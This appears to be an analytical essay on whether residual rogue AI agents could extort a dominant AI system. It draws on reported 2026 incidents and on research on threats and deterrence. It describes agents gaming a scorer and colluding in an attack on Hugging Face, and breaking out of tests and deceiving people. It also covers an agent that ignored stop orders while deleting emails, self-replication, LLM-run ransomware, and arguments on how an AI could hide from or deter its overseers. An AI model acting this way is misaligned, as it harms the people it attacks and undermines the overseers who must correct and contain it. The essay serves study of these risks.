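# Could weaker AI agents extort a dominant AI system?

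## What would it mean for a weaker AI to extort a dominant one?

Extortion of a dominant AI system by a weaker one is a hypothetical problem in the study of conflict between AIs. In a simple case, one AI system, together with the company or government that runs it, has grown so strong that nobody else could defeat it. An older model, several generations behind, still runs on servers rented under false names. It threatens to wreck the water supply of a city that the strong system protects unless it receives a fixed amount of computing power every month. The old model would lose an open fight at once, but the strong system has to find the servers first, and it may not find them before the old model carries out its threat.

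A *dominant AI system* is an AI, or an AI and its controllers, that no rival or coalition of rivals could overpower. A world with one such power is *unipolar*, and a world with several comparable powers is *multipolar*. A dominant system can still care about people, buildings or data that a much weaker party can harm. If we defined dominance as immunity from every kind of harm, extorting a dominant system would be impossible by definition.

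The old model could have got there in two ways. Its developer may have published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with *open weights*, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Or the model may have escaped the control of the people who ran it. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A *rogue agent* is one that acts against the instructions of its developer or operator and that they cannot reliably stop. A *residual agent* is an AI agent, rogue or run on open weights, that is still active outside the dominant system's control after that system has become dominant. Many residual agents might be harmless, such as a forgotten customer-service bot.

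### Whose threat is it?

A human criminal could send the same message with the old model's help. A gang could download an open-weight model, use it to break into the waterworks and demand money. The model would make the gang more capable, but this would still be ordinary extortion, in which people set the price, can withdraw the demand and can be arrested.

The situation is different when an AI's operator is absent or careless. Someone might tell an agent to keep itself funded, leave it running and lose interest. That person set the goal but didn't choose the threat, and there may be nobody left who could call it off. An AI might also act on goals of its own, which its training happened to produce and no developer or operator asked for. Then there is no human behind the demand for a dominant system to find. The puzzle about AI extortion concerns these abandoned and self-directed agents rather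 than the gang.

In practice the cases are hard to tell apart. In *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Krueger (2026) lists three incidents from successive weeks of early 2026. An AI agent published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to his project. An agent used by Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated orders to stop. A Chinese agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger regards three cases in three weeks as a pattern and concludes that rogue AI is no longer hypothetical.

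It is fair to call these agents "rogue", but premature to conclude anything stronger. Yue's agent comes closest to the definition above because it kept going while its operator was at the keyboard telling it to stop, but a malfunction could cause that without the agent having any goal. The attack on the engineer is harder to classify because the published article doesn't show whether an operator set the agent up to fight for its code and then walked away, or the agent came up with the idea itself. The attack was also not extortion, because the agent didn't first threaten to publish the article and offer to drop it in return for something.

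### Extortion, trade and retaliation

*Extortion* means threatening to make another party worse off than it would otherwise be unless it gives something up. The hard part of this definition is deciding how well off the party would otherwise be. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, Baumann says extortion is fairly hard to define and uses an example to show why. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

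If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she carries out her threat, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Between these two outcomes, the payment resembles an ordinary bargain, because it leaves both of them richer. Baumann agrees that, in payoffs alone, extortion is equivalent to haggling over the gains from trade. The difference appears only when we include a third outcome, in which Alice never makes a threat. She would then have no reason to spend $500 on hurting Bob, and both would keep their $10,000. Compared with that outcome, paying costs Bob $1,000 and gains him nothing.

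Baumann calls the starting point the "default option" and tentatively suggests that it is whatever an agent would have done if it had simply pursued its own interest. Baumann defines positive-sum trade as the parties changing what they do in a way that leaves both better off than this default. In extortion, one party threatens to leave the other worse off than the default unless the other hands over resources such as money or time. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it is a response to something uncooperative or harmful that the other side did.

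The old model on its hidden servers could trade, extort or retaliate. Suppose it has found a flaw in the software that runs the waterworks and would not use it if left alone. If it offers to reveal the flaw in exchange for computing power, it is trading, and the city becomes safer. If it threatens to use the flaw unless it gets the same computing power, it is committing extortion. It is retaliating if it makes no demand and damages the pumps only after the dominant system has tried to destroy it.

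In Baumann's account, carrying out a threat usually leaves the extortionist worse off and at best gains it nothing. This makes *follow-through*, which means carrying out a threat after the other side has refused, a puzzle in its own right. Once Bob has said no, pressing the button only makes Alice poorer. *Credible commitment*, which means binding oneself to a future action in a way the other side has good reason to believe, is therefore important.

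The test of the default option does not always give a clear answer. Baumann gives the example of a law that punishes bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past. The law threatens to make him worse off than that unless he gives up his time, so by the definition the state is extorting him. Hardly anyone sees it that way, because the average person benefits from such a law and the arrangement could equally be called a trade. Baumann concludes that people may object to extortion less because of the form of the threat than because of the general effect of allowing such threats.

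A threat from a residual agent can fit Baumann's definitions of both extortion and retaliation. Suppose that the dominant system deletes every stray AI it finds, and that the old model asks for no computing power, only to be left running, and threatens the waterworks if it is not. Deletion is what the dominant system would do by default, so the old model is demanding a concession under threat of harm, which is extortion. But deletion also harms the old model, and a threat to answer a harmful act is a threat of retaliation. Which label we choose depends on whether a stray AI has any claim to go on existing, which the theory of threats cannot settle. The choice matters because a dominant system that refused all extortion on principle would have to decide whether the rule covers a demand to be left alone.

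### Does a lone victor have anyone to fight?

Research on conflict between AIs began with scenarios in which several strong systems face one another, rather than one dominant system facing weaker ones. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* takes up the problem of bargaining failure from an earlier research agenda by Jesse Clifton and describes it as a risk of multipolar scenarios. In a bargaining failure, every side ends up much worse off than under an agreement they could have reached. Torges uses the Cold War as a model. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they nearly caused one in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

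Torges argues that making the negotiators more intelligent would not have removed the danger, because two highly intelligent parties can still disagree about what counts as an acceptable deal. They can also start with different beliefs about each other, so that one mistakes the other's genuine threat for a bluff. *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni's introduction to risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, also lists conflict between AIs with different goals as a possible cause of such suffering. If the AIs fail to compromise, they may do great harm as a tactic, even though none of them wants the harm for its own sake.

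One objection is that a war needs at least two sides. If one AI has already won, it has no rival left to bargain with, and humans would be too weak and disunited to take the rival's place. Critics have made this point mostly in comments on online forums where people discuss this research, and seldom at greater length. Some add that a world of several comparable AIs would not last, because the first to pull ahead would hold the others down. Others point out that wars between states were rare in the decades after 1990, when the United States was by far the strongest military power, and argue that a hopelessly weaker side gives in or loses quickly.

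Research on AI conflict gives this objection some support. DiGiovanni suggests that the first AI able both to beat its competitors and to lock in its own goals could bring about a state of the world that lasts a very long time. Torges considers having developers build one joint system instead of several rival ones, because AI systems would then not bargain directly with each other. If this is right, conflict research is mainly useful before one AI becomes dominant.

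Even a party that would lose any war can still do damage that the winner will not accept. In one of Baumann's examples, terrorists capture an American journalist and threaten to kill her unless the US government pays $1 million. They could not defeat the United States, but they have much to gain and, on the most plausible reading, not much to lose. Baumann thinks the government does better never to pay, partly because paying would invite other groups to demand ransom too. But the terrorists can still kill the journalist if the government refuses. Many such episodes occurred in the peaceful decades after 1990, but a count of wars between states leaves them out.

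The same reasoning applies to nuclear strategy on a larger scale. Luisa Rodriguez, in a summary of a podcast episode on AI and nuclear deterrence, reports that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. A hypothetical country with 200 warheads would still have about ten, enough to destroy ten cities. The attacker would need near certainty of destroying them all, which the episode's guests think would be extremely hard for AI to provide.

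Torges's proposal has the same gap. Torges notes that a joint system prevents bargaining between AIs only as long as all developers take part. A residual agent may come from a developer who never joined. It may also come from one who joined after publishing the weights of an earlier model, because merging the leading projects doesn't remove copies already on other people's machines.

Long experience with states and kidnappers supports this reply, but there is much less support for applying it to a residual AI agent facing a dominant AI system. That argument seems to exist in print only as brief remarks, without a worked-out model. Critics also respond that nuclear deterrence works partly because governments are attached to their citizens and because a badly damaged country has to fear its neighbours. An AI system might have no such attachment to anything on Earth. It could keep copies of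 itself elsewhere, and it might regard the loss of a city or a continent as small compared with everything it expects to control later.

This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that a dominant system that protects human beings, the kind most people would hope for, would be easier to extort by threatening them than one that is indifferent to them. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving a protective system a *surrogate goal*, an added goal that draws threats towards something whose loss does no real harm.

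The reply's other weak point is that the old model may not survive an attack. Nuclear powers build their arsenals to survive one, and can do so openly, but the old model can only hide. The reply therefore depends on how good the dominant system is at *interception*, which means finding and disabling a threatener before it can carry out its threat. If interception were nearly perfect, the critics would be right.

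### Which steps can present evidence test?

No dominant AI system exists. Several companies build models of comparable strength, and none could overpower the rest of the world. Nobody has therefore observed a residual agent as defined above, let alone one that extorts anyone.

Researchers can still test some steps in the argument. They can check whether agents ignore orders to stop, as Yue's did, and whether agents take computing power without permission. They can put a model in a situation where a threat would serve its goal and see whether it makes one. They can also measure how much damage a model of a given strength can do to real software, and find out whether anyone can remove published weights from circulation.

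In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera discusses incidents involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and advises scepticism about claims that such models have "gone rogue". The incidents arose in "capture-the-flag" tests, in which the model's task is to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden item. A model that breaks into more than its testers intended can do damage and was not contained, but it was not necessarily pursuing a goal of its own, since breaking in was its assignment.

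The steps that depend on the dominant AI cannot be tested for now. No experiment can pit a hidden agent against an AI that really is dominant, so nobody can measure how quickly such an AI would find the agent, or observe what it would value and whether it would give in. Researchers can study those questions only through game theory and analogies to hostage-taking and nuclear deterrence, where both sides have always been human.

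## Which AI agents could stay outside a dominant system's control?

The old model on its rented servers can threaten a waterworks only while it is running. A file of weights on a disk does nothing until a person or a program loads it into a computer with enough memory and keeps that computer powered and connected. So it is most useful to sort the candidates by who supplies the computer, because the supplier can usually take it away.

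An agent that runs on open weights is the hardest to switch off. A cloud company can close the account behind a rented server, but the agent's owner can open another account elsewhere, and so can the agent if it has saved a copy of itself. A dominant system would have to find every copy, or control every machine that could run one, to shut the agent down permanently.

Developers keep *closed weights* on their own servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. A closed model could become a residual agent only if somebody stole its weights or the model itself copied them to an outside computer. It would then be about as hard to recall as a published model, though there would be fewer copies to find. It would probably also be more capable, since open models trail the best closed ones.

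Other agents have no model of their own. They consist of written instructions, a memory file and some tools on an ordinary computer, and they send each question to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Participants in online discussions of AI risk treat copying such an agent as a separate danger from copying a model, because it requires much less skill. The instructions and memory take up hardly any space, so the agent can spread to a thousand computers in minutes, but all the copies stop working when the provider closes the account they use.

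Criminals have found a way to avoid account bans by running an attack tool on AI models that other people have left open to the internet. Those people pay for the computing, and no provider can ban the operators' account. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, 2026). The tool's operators mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it their full instructions, which were to look for new targets, break in, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, many from senders looking for exposed models or trying out stolen keys.

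People ran this tool and expected to profit from it, so it was not a rogue agent. Symantec also captured the instructions but not the results, so the decoy doesn't show how often the tool succeeded. Even so, the case weakens the assumption that an agent without its own model stops working as soon as its provider cuts it off. The agent could switch to someone else's exposed model and use it until the owner noticed the bill. A dominant system could respond by closing the exposed models itself, which is much easier than finding every copy of a published model.

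### Breaking out is not yet getting away

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of event that the phrase "rogue AI" covers. An agent breaks in when it enters a computer system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the closed environment its developer meant to keep it in. In a full escape, it would keep running beyond its developer's reach. In insider infiltration, it would work in secret within an organisation's own systems. As of October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps close.

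By then, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or tests, as Tom's Guide reported in *AI agents are going rogue*. The Google, Meta and Anthropic agents could already reach the internet because someone had set up their test environments incorrectly. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm, Irregular, made the mistake, and the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them. OpenAI later said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected.

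Some agents also tried to deceive people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said in August that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had sustained potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that this included attempts to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. Such deception matters for survival because an agent that wants to rent a server under a false name must get past any checks the seller makes, and it may need a person to do what it cannot do itself.

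None of these agents is known to have permanently escaped its developer. An agent that has broken out of a test may still be running on its developer's hardware, in which case it stops when the developer stops the test. In the next incident OpenAI disclosed, on 18 November, the agent did not escape either. It wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, as the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

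### Could agents hide inside an AI company?

A rogue agent might not have to leave its developer. METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI agents can act on their own, examined this possibility in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report is about a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored them.

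METR assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed against the companies' safeguards). It concluded that the internal agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. However, they lacked the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to withstand serious security and monitoring.

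Cheating on tasks could give a model a motive to seek computers of its own, though the motive may seem the least likely of the three. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to pursue a solution by whatever means they can find, or more exactly to convince people that they have found one. METR observed agents routinely trying to cheat on its hardest tasks. Extra computing power that nobody is watching would help an agent cheat, so it could start a rogue deployment without caring about its own survival.

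A residual agent needs a robust deployment, because one that collapses the first time someone checks the servers will not outlast the rise of a dominant system. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its finding about small deployments is a judgement of what agents could do, not the discovery of a hidden deployment.

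The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information, and they could redact that information. METR also admits that it sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. These arrangements seem more likely to have led METR to understate the danger than to overstate it, although METR stands by its conclusions.

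If one company's AI became dominant, agents hidden in that company's data centres would be running on machines the dominant system controlled. It might not know they were there, but it could search those machines more easily than any others. Agents hidden at a rival company would be more likely to stay outside its control, at least until it gained access to the rival's machines.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

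The best evidence on how rogue agents behave in a group comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

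OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on a capture-the-flag task. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. An agent with an impossible task set up a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and within a few hours more than 50 other agents were using it.

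About 1,200 agents eventually took part and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them were trying to make the automatic scorer pass them on tasks they could not do honestly. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. The aim was to find records that would show how the scorer worked.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents used shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, although coordination sometimes failed and led to conflict.

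The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments for the group that would probably ruin their own tasks. Some agreed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

Most surprisingly, the agents needed little persuasion to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly joined. The investigators found in the agents' reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers.

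A residual agent would therefore not necessarily be alone. Agents that have never been in contact can start working together within hours, and what they learn can outlast any one of them. The agent that founded the board handed its research to another with the same task and a bigger budget. If a dominant system destroyed one member of such a group, the others might still have that member's plans.

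But these agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They faced the same scorer, and most were copies of the same model. The short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to one internal OpenAI model and only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Residual agents might come from different developers, run on weights altered by different people, and have different goals. The incident is weak evidence about whether such a mixed group would keep cooperating. It also involved no demand or threat. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face had information they thought would help.

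The incident is mixed evidence on survival. Activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, and no counterattack by a defender was needed. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer.

OpenAI was slow to notice suspicious activity on its own systems, detecting it on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, according to the Hindustan Times. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have triggered an earlier response. In a presentation that Greenblatt cites, OpenAI said that agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May. The compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure also continued after 13 July. The outside investigation, which covered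 one week and about 1,300 transcripts, included neither the message board use nor the continued compromise.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. That is a fair description, but an owner can lose control of a machine either by being unable to turn it off or by not knowing that anything is wrong. At first, OpenAI did not know that anything was wrong. It still owned the hardware, and an agent on someone else's hardware in another country would have been considerably harder to stop.

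### Can a model copy itself and stay alive?

To keep running without its developer's hardware, an agent has to move to other machines. AISI has tested models on the steps this would take, and their success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled environments, and AISI cautions that success there does not mean a model could do the same under real conditions. Copying files to a server that is already set up solves only the technical part of the problem. Outside a test, a model must also find the server, pay for it and avoid being noticed by the people who run it.

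A more recent experiment did not use a waiting server. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next, guided by an AI model. According to the *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that collects and scores news of this kind, the worm broke into machines on a closed test network of 33 computers and copied itself between them. The model ran on graphics processors in the machines the worm had taken over. Because this kind of worm doesn't depend on a provider, nobody can stop it by closing an account.

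The tracker is not a strong source, as it gives only a short summary of the experiment. Its forecasting is also a reason for caution, because it once gave 16 August 2026 as its best guess for when agents would become self-sustaining, but in October Sourbut still regarded full escape as hypothetical. The experiment also used a closed network of 33 machines, whereas on the open internet owners repair flaws and investigators take infected servers offline.

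People who have argued online about AI self-replication disagree mostly about what would happen after an agent first copied itself. To grow, a population of agents would have to earn money and turn it into computing power. Sceptics concede that it might be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but they think it would be much easier to stop them from buying computing power, because most of it comes from a limited number of sellers. They add that a larger population would be detected sooner because it would do more. The other side replies that agents of roughly human ability might be very hard to eliminate completely, even if their numbers stayed small and governments made a determined effort.

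Both positions may well be right, since authorities could keep rogue agents from multiplying without ever getting rid of the last few. A few copies with little hardware could hardly take over the world, but one surviving agent might be enough for extortion.

### How much hardware does one copy need?

A model's memory requirement follows from its size. Each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the weights, takes up a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The largest open models have on the order of a trillion parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, a trillion parameters fill 2,000 gigabytes. Engineers can round them to 4 bits each at some cost in accuracy, which brings the total down:

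1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 500 gigabytes

To answer at a useful speed, the model needs these 500 gigabytes in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which rules out a laptop. The weights alone require seven data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so in practice it runs on a server with eight GPUs. Such a server costs as much as a house in many places and draws several kilowatts when busy.

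Storing the model is far easier than running it. A pocket-sized drive can hold 500 gigabytes and needs no power while stored. Someone could also run the model from ordinary memory or a disk, at a fraction of the normal speed. That would be too slow for a business serving customers, but an agent with a year to prepare a threat might accept it.

Smaller models can run on widely available computers. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with 70 billion takes up 35 gigabytes and runs on a good workstation. Models of this size make more mistakes on long tasks, which alone makes them less likely to stay hidden for years without help. They can still write a convincing email, follow a plan drawn up by a stronger model, and operate software written by others. The Toronto worm also suggests that a model small enough to run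 on captured machines can carry out some break-ins, at least on a test network.

A dominant system could therefore begin its search with large servers. There are far fewer of them than laptops, their sellers keep records, and their electricity use is hard to hide. If the system controlled or monitored most of the world's GPU servers, a trillion-parameter agent would have few places to run at full speed. But a search for small models would have to cover hundreds of millions of ordinary computers, most of them owned by people who have done nothing wrong.

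### Would an agent that can hide from people be able to hide from a stronger AI?

All the evidence so far comes from agents that faced human beings. Companies and governments cannot find every rogue agent, but this is weak evidence that a dominant AI system would miss some too, because much of what protects agents now is human slowness. OpenAI's agents were able to fill a message board with tens of thousands of messages because nobody was reading it. An AI that far outclassed every rival could read every such log as it was written, repair the flaws that agents use to break in, and compare payments, electricity bills and network traffic across whole countries.

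A hidden agent running on open weights would also be unusually easy to predict if it behaved much like the published model. The dominant system could download the same weights, run thousands of copies in the hidden agent's position and see where they tended to hide. This method would be less reliable if someone had altered the weights. It would also be less reliable if the agent had picked its hiding place at random, because the copies would not reveal which place it had picked.

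There are also reasons to think that some agents would survive. An unpowered drive in a drawer sends out no signal, so even a more intelligent system would need a physical search to find it, and a dominant system that protects people might refuse to search every home. Copies could also have been spreading for years before the system became dominant, and many of the records that might have led to them would be gone.

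The more hidden agents there are, the more likely it also is that at least one escapes detection. Suppose there are 100, and the dominant system has a 99% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one agent would stay hidden in almost two cases out of three. Even with a 99.9% chance of finding each, at least one would stay hidden about one time in ten.

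The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each agent's chance of escaping detection is independent of the others'. A hundred copies of one model are likely to hide in similar ways, so a method that finds one may find nearly all of them. The calculation is more plausible for agents that run on different models or have different people helping them. A dominant system might eliminate whole groups of similar agents at once and still miss a few unusual ones.

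On balance, surviving against today's authorities would be weak evidence that an agent could survive against a dominant AI. If rogue agents could not last a month against human investigators, however, there would be little reason to expect them to last against a more capable AI. So far, no agent is known to have survived even against human investigators. The most likely survivors would be copies that nobody is running, followed by small agents that do very little. An agent that wanted to extort anyone would be less safe, because it would need enough computing power to do serious damage and would have to make its demand known.

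## What could a weaker AI agent threaten, and has one extorted anyone yet?

How much damage an agent must threaten depends on what its target cares about. Suppose the old model on its rented servers can shut off a city's drinking water. A dominant system that protects the people of the city has a reason to negotiate. A system that cares only about building more computers can ignore the threat, as long as none of its computers need the city's water for cooling. The old model has the same abilities in both cases, but it has *leverage*, the power to get something by threatening, only in the first.

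### Does caring about people make an AI easier to extort?

People are hard to defend because they live all over the planet, depend on water, electricity and medicine, and can't be restored from a backup. A dominant AI system can protect its own software more easily, by copying it to a hundred data centres and guarding every one. An agent too weak to break into any of those data centres might still break into a hospital's computers, and if the dominant system values the patients, threatening them may be enough to extort it.

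Humane values also limit what a system will do in its own defence. In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought up Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman, a researcher, replied that the stronger army in both wars could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational constraints kept it from easily suppressing local violence. He didn't think an AI ruler would have the same trouble, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. An indifferent AI wouldn't object to such surveillance, but a protective one might, just as it might refuse to search every home.

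An indifferent system still has things to lose, such as its hardware, its energy supply and its plans. It can guard or duplicate most of these far more easily than a protective system can guard people. But threats against people might also work on it in two situations.

An AI that is indifferent to people may still need their labor. Shulman points out that an AI that killed off humanity would temporarily lose the workers who could build its robots, and that chip factories depend on huge supply chains. Until machines could do all that work, the AI would protect the people doing it.

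The dominant AI may also obey a small group of people. Even if the AI cares about nothing except its orders, a weaker agent could frighten the people who give them. Shulman suggests that a rogue AI could threaten individual leaders with assassination, which might sway even a ruler who would sacrifice a city.

Apart from those situations, a humane AI does seem easier to extort, because more threats can hurt it. But it wouldn't necessarily pay more often. A system that cares about current hostages presumably also cares about future ones, whom a payment might endanger. An indifferent system would have no such reason to refuse if paying cost less than a new server.

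### What could an agent damage?

Computer networks, and the power grids and waterworks that depend on them, are the most realistic targets, because AI agents already break into computers. Attacks on them could hurt both kinds of dominant system, since a power cut stops both hospitals and data centres. However, a dominant system could prevent many attacks and often undo the damage from the rest, and faster repairs would weaken the threat.

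A different kind of threat is to destroy something both sides want. In Shulman's example of war between star systems, a small civilisation facing a larger attacker might turn its stars into black holes and use up most of the energy before the attacker arrived, leaving little worth conquering. He compares this to scorched earth, though he doesn't claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage overall. The threat doesn't rely on pity, so it could work on an indifferent AI. But the agent making the threat has to control the resource first, and an agent on rented servers controls almost nothing that a dominant system couldn't replace.

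An agent could also threaten to create suffering. DiGiovanni's worry about AIs that do great harm as a tactic applies here. The agent might torture people it had captured. If computer programs can suffer, it might instead create minds to hurt, which would take only a computer and no access to anything the dominant system guards. A system that protected only its own citizens would have no reason to give in, so a system is more exposed to this threat the more widely it cares about suffering.

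Such a threat may well not work, because nobody knows whether software can suffer, and a dominant system might be unable to check that the agent was doing what it claimed. The agent's hardware also limits how many minds it can run. If a mind needs about as much computing as a large language model, an agent with one server could run only a few.

A biological attack is the clearest example of a threat that works only if the dominant system wants to protect people, since a disease kills people but leaves servers running. It could also do enormous harm relative to the equipment it requires, which is why Shulman's argument about deterrence starts from it.

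### Could an AI with little hardware deter a far stronger opponent?

Shulman was describing AIs in conflict with humanity. He says nuclear weapons require uranium mines and centrifuges, while biological weapons depend much less on physical equipment and more on scientific skill. The Soviet Union had about 50,000 people working on bioweapons but in his view didn't develop much with the technology of the day. An AI far ahead of human scientists might achieve more with much less.

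He argues that an AI that could kill most people on Earth would be in a position like that of the superpowers under *mutually assured destruction*, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Governments may plan to destroy the server farms if the AIs on them misbehave, but they would hesitate if the AI had shown that it could kill most of their citizens in return.

Patel objected that a government might rather lose most of its population than hand all power to an AI. Shulman answered that refusing would mean certain death now, while accepting would buy time to catch up and bring promises of good treatment that might be true. He argued that the threat would hold off many countermeasures and give the AI a strong starting position, because governments negotiate differently with a nuclear power than with a lone criminal. He didn't claim that the threat alone would let an AI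 take over.

He also thinks the AI might not fear retaliation. Developers constantly create and destroy copies of a model during training, so the goals that survive training probably include little concern for any single copy. If a few copies survived the war with equipment that could rebuild an industrial economy, the AI might accept losing everything else. Shulman calls such equipment a very extreme technological demand. He notes that large server farms are easy to identify, which makes an AI most vulnerable early on.

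Not all of this applies if the target is a stronger AI instead of humanity. The point about equipment holds up best, because a biological attack needs no more hardware against a smarter opponent. But unlike Shulman's AI, a residual agent would be less advanced than the opponent trying to develop a cure. A dominant system could probably detect an outbreak sooner and design treatments faster than human governments could.

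A threat of mass death would deter the dominant system only if that system protects people or still needs them. The system wouldn't have to fear certain death itself, because a residual agent can't destroy it. The destruction therefore wouldn't be mutual. If the agent carried out the threat, the system would lose people it values, while the agent would probably lose everything.

A residual agent is easier to deter than the AI Shulman had in mind. It may have only a few copies and no factories, and after an attack the dominant system would still be there to hunt down any remaining copies. An agent with long-term goals would have a lot to lose, unless it expected the dominant system to delete it anyway.

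Shulman's AI could also play governments off against one another by offering advanced technology to those that had fallen behind. In a unipolar world, there is no rival power to sell to, and the dominant system already has better technology than the agent.

A much narrower argument remains. By threatening an attack, a weak agent might, like a hostage-taker, deter a protective system from one particular action, such as hunting it down, if the system couldn't find the agent or contain the attack in time.

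### A ransom note written by a language model

The real cases are far smaller. On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key.

According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. It collected passwords and keys from that machine, then moved to its real target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. It then deleted whole databases. Its code included a comment that the data had already been backed up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

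Clark has good reasons for thinking that a model carried out the intrusion. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code. Many included written explanations of why each step made sense, which human intruders rarely add to commands they will use once. After one failed login, it worked out what had gone wrong and sent a correct fix within 31 seconds.

Paying the ransom could not have restored the data, because the agent generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere.

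The money might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, which appears often in language models' training data. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from memory or an operator supplied it.

The model may have done less on its own than it appears. Somebody presumably set the agent up, but Sysdig never saw its instructions, so the report doesn't establish whether a person or the model chose the victim or decided to demand a ransom. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig had not seen it steal, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a person had directed it to the target. Brandefense (2026), a cybersecurity company, also warns that the account comes from a single vendor's research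 team and has no independent confirmation.

The same email contact turned up again later in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes new ransomware designed to encrypt trained AI models and their training data. Clark estimates that rebuilding one company's customised model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. This program stored its key in a form the attacker could later unlock, so a victim who paid could in principle have recovered the files.

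The new ransomware is the closest thing yet to a threat against an AI's own assets, the kind of threat that could hurt even an indifferent system. But it targeted businesses that might not have backups, and a dominant AI presumably would have them.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

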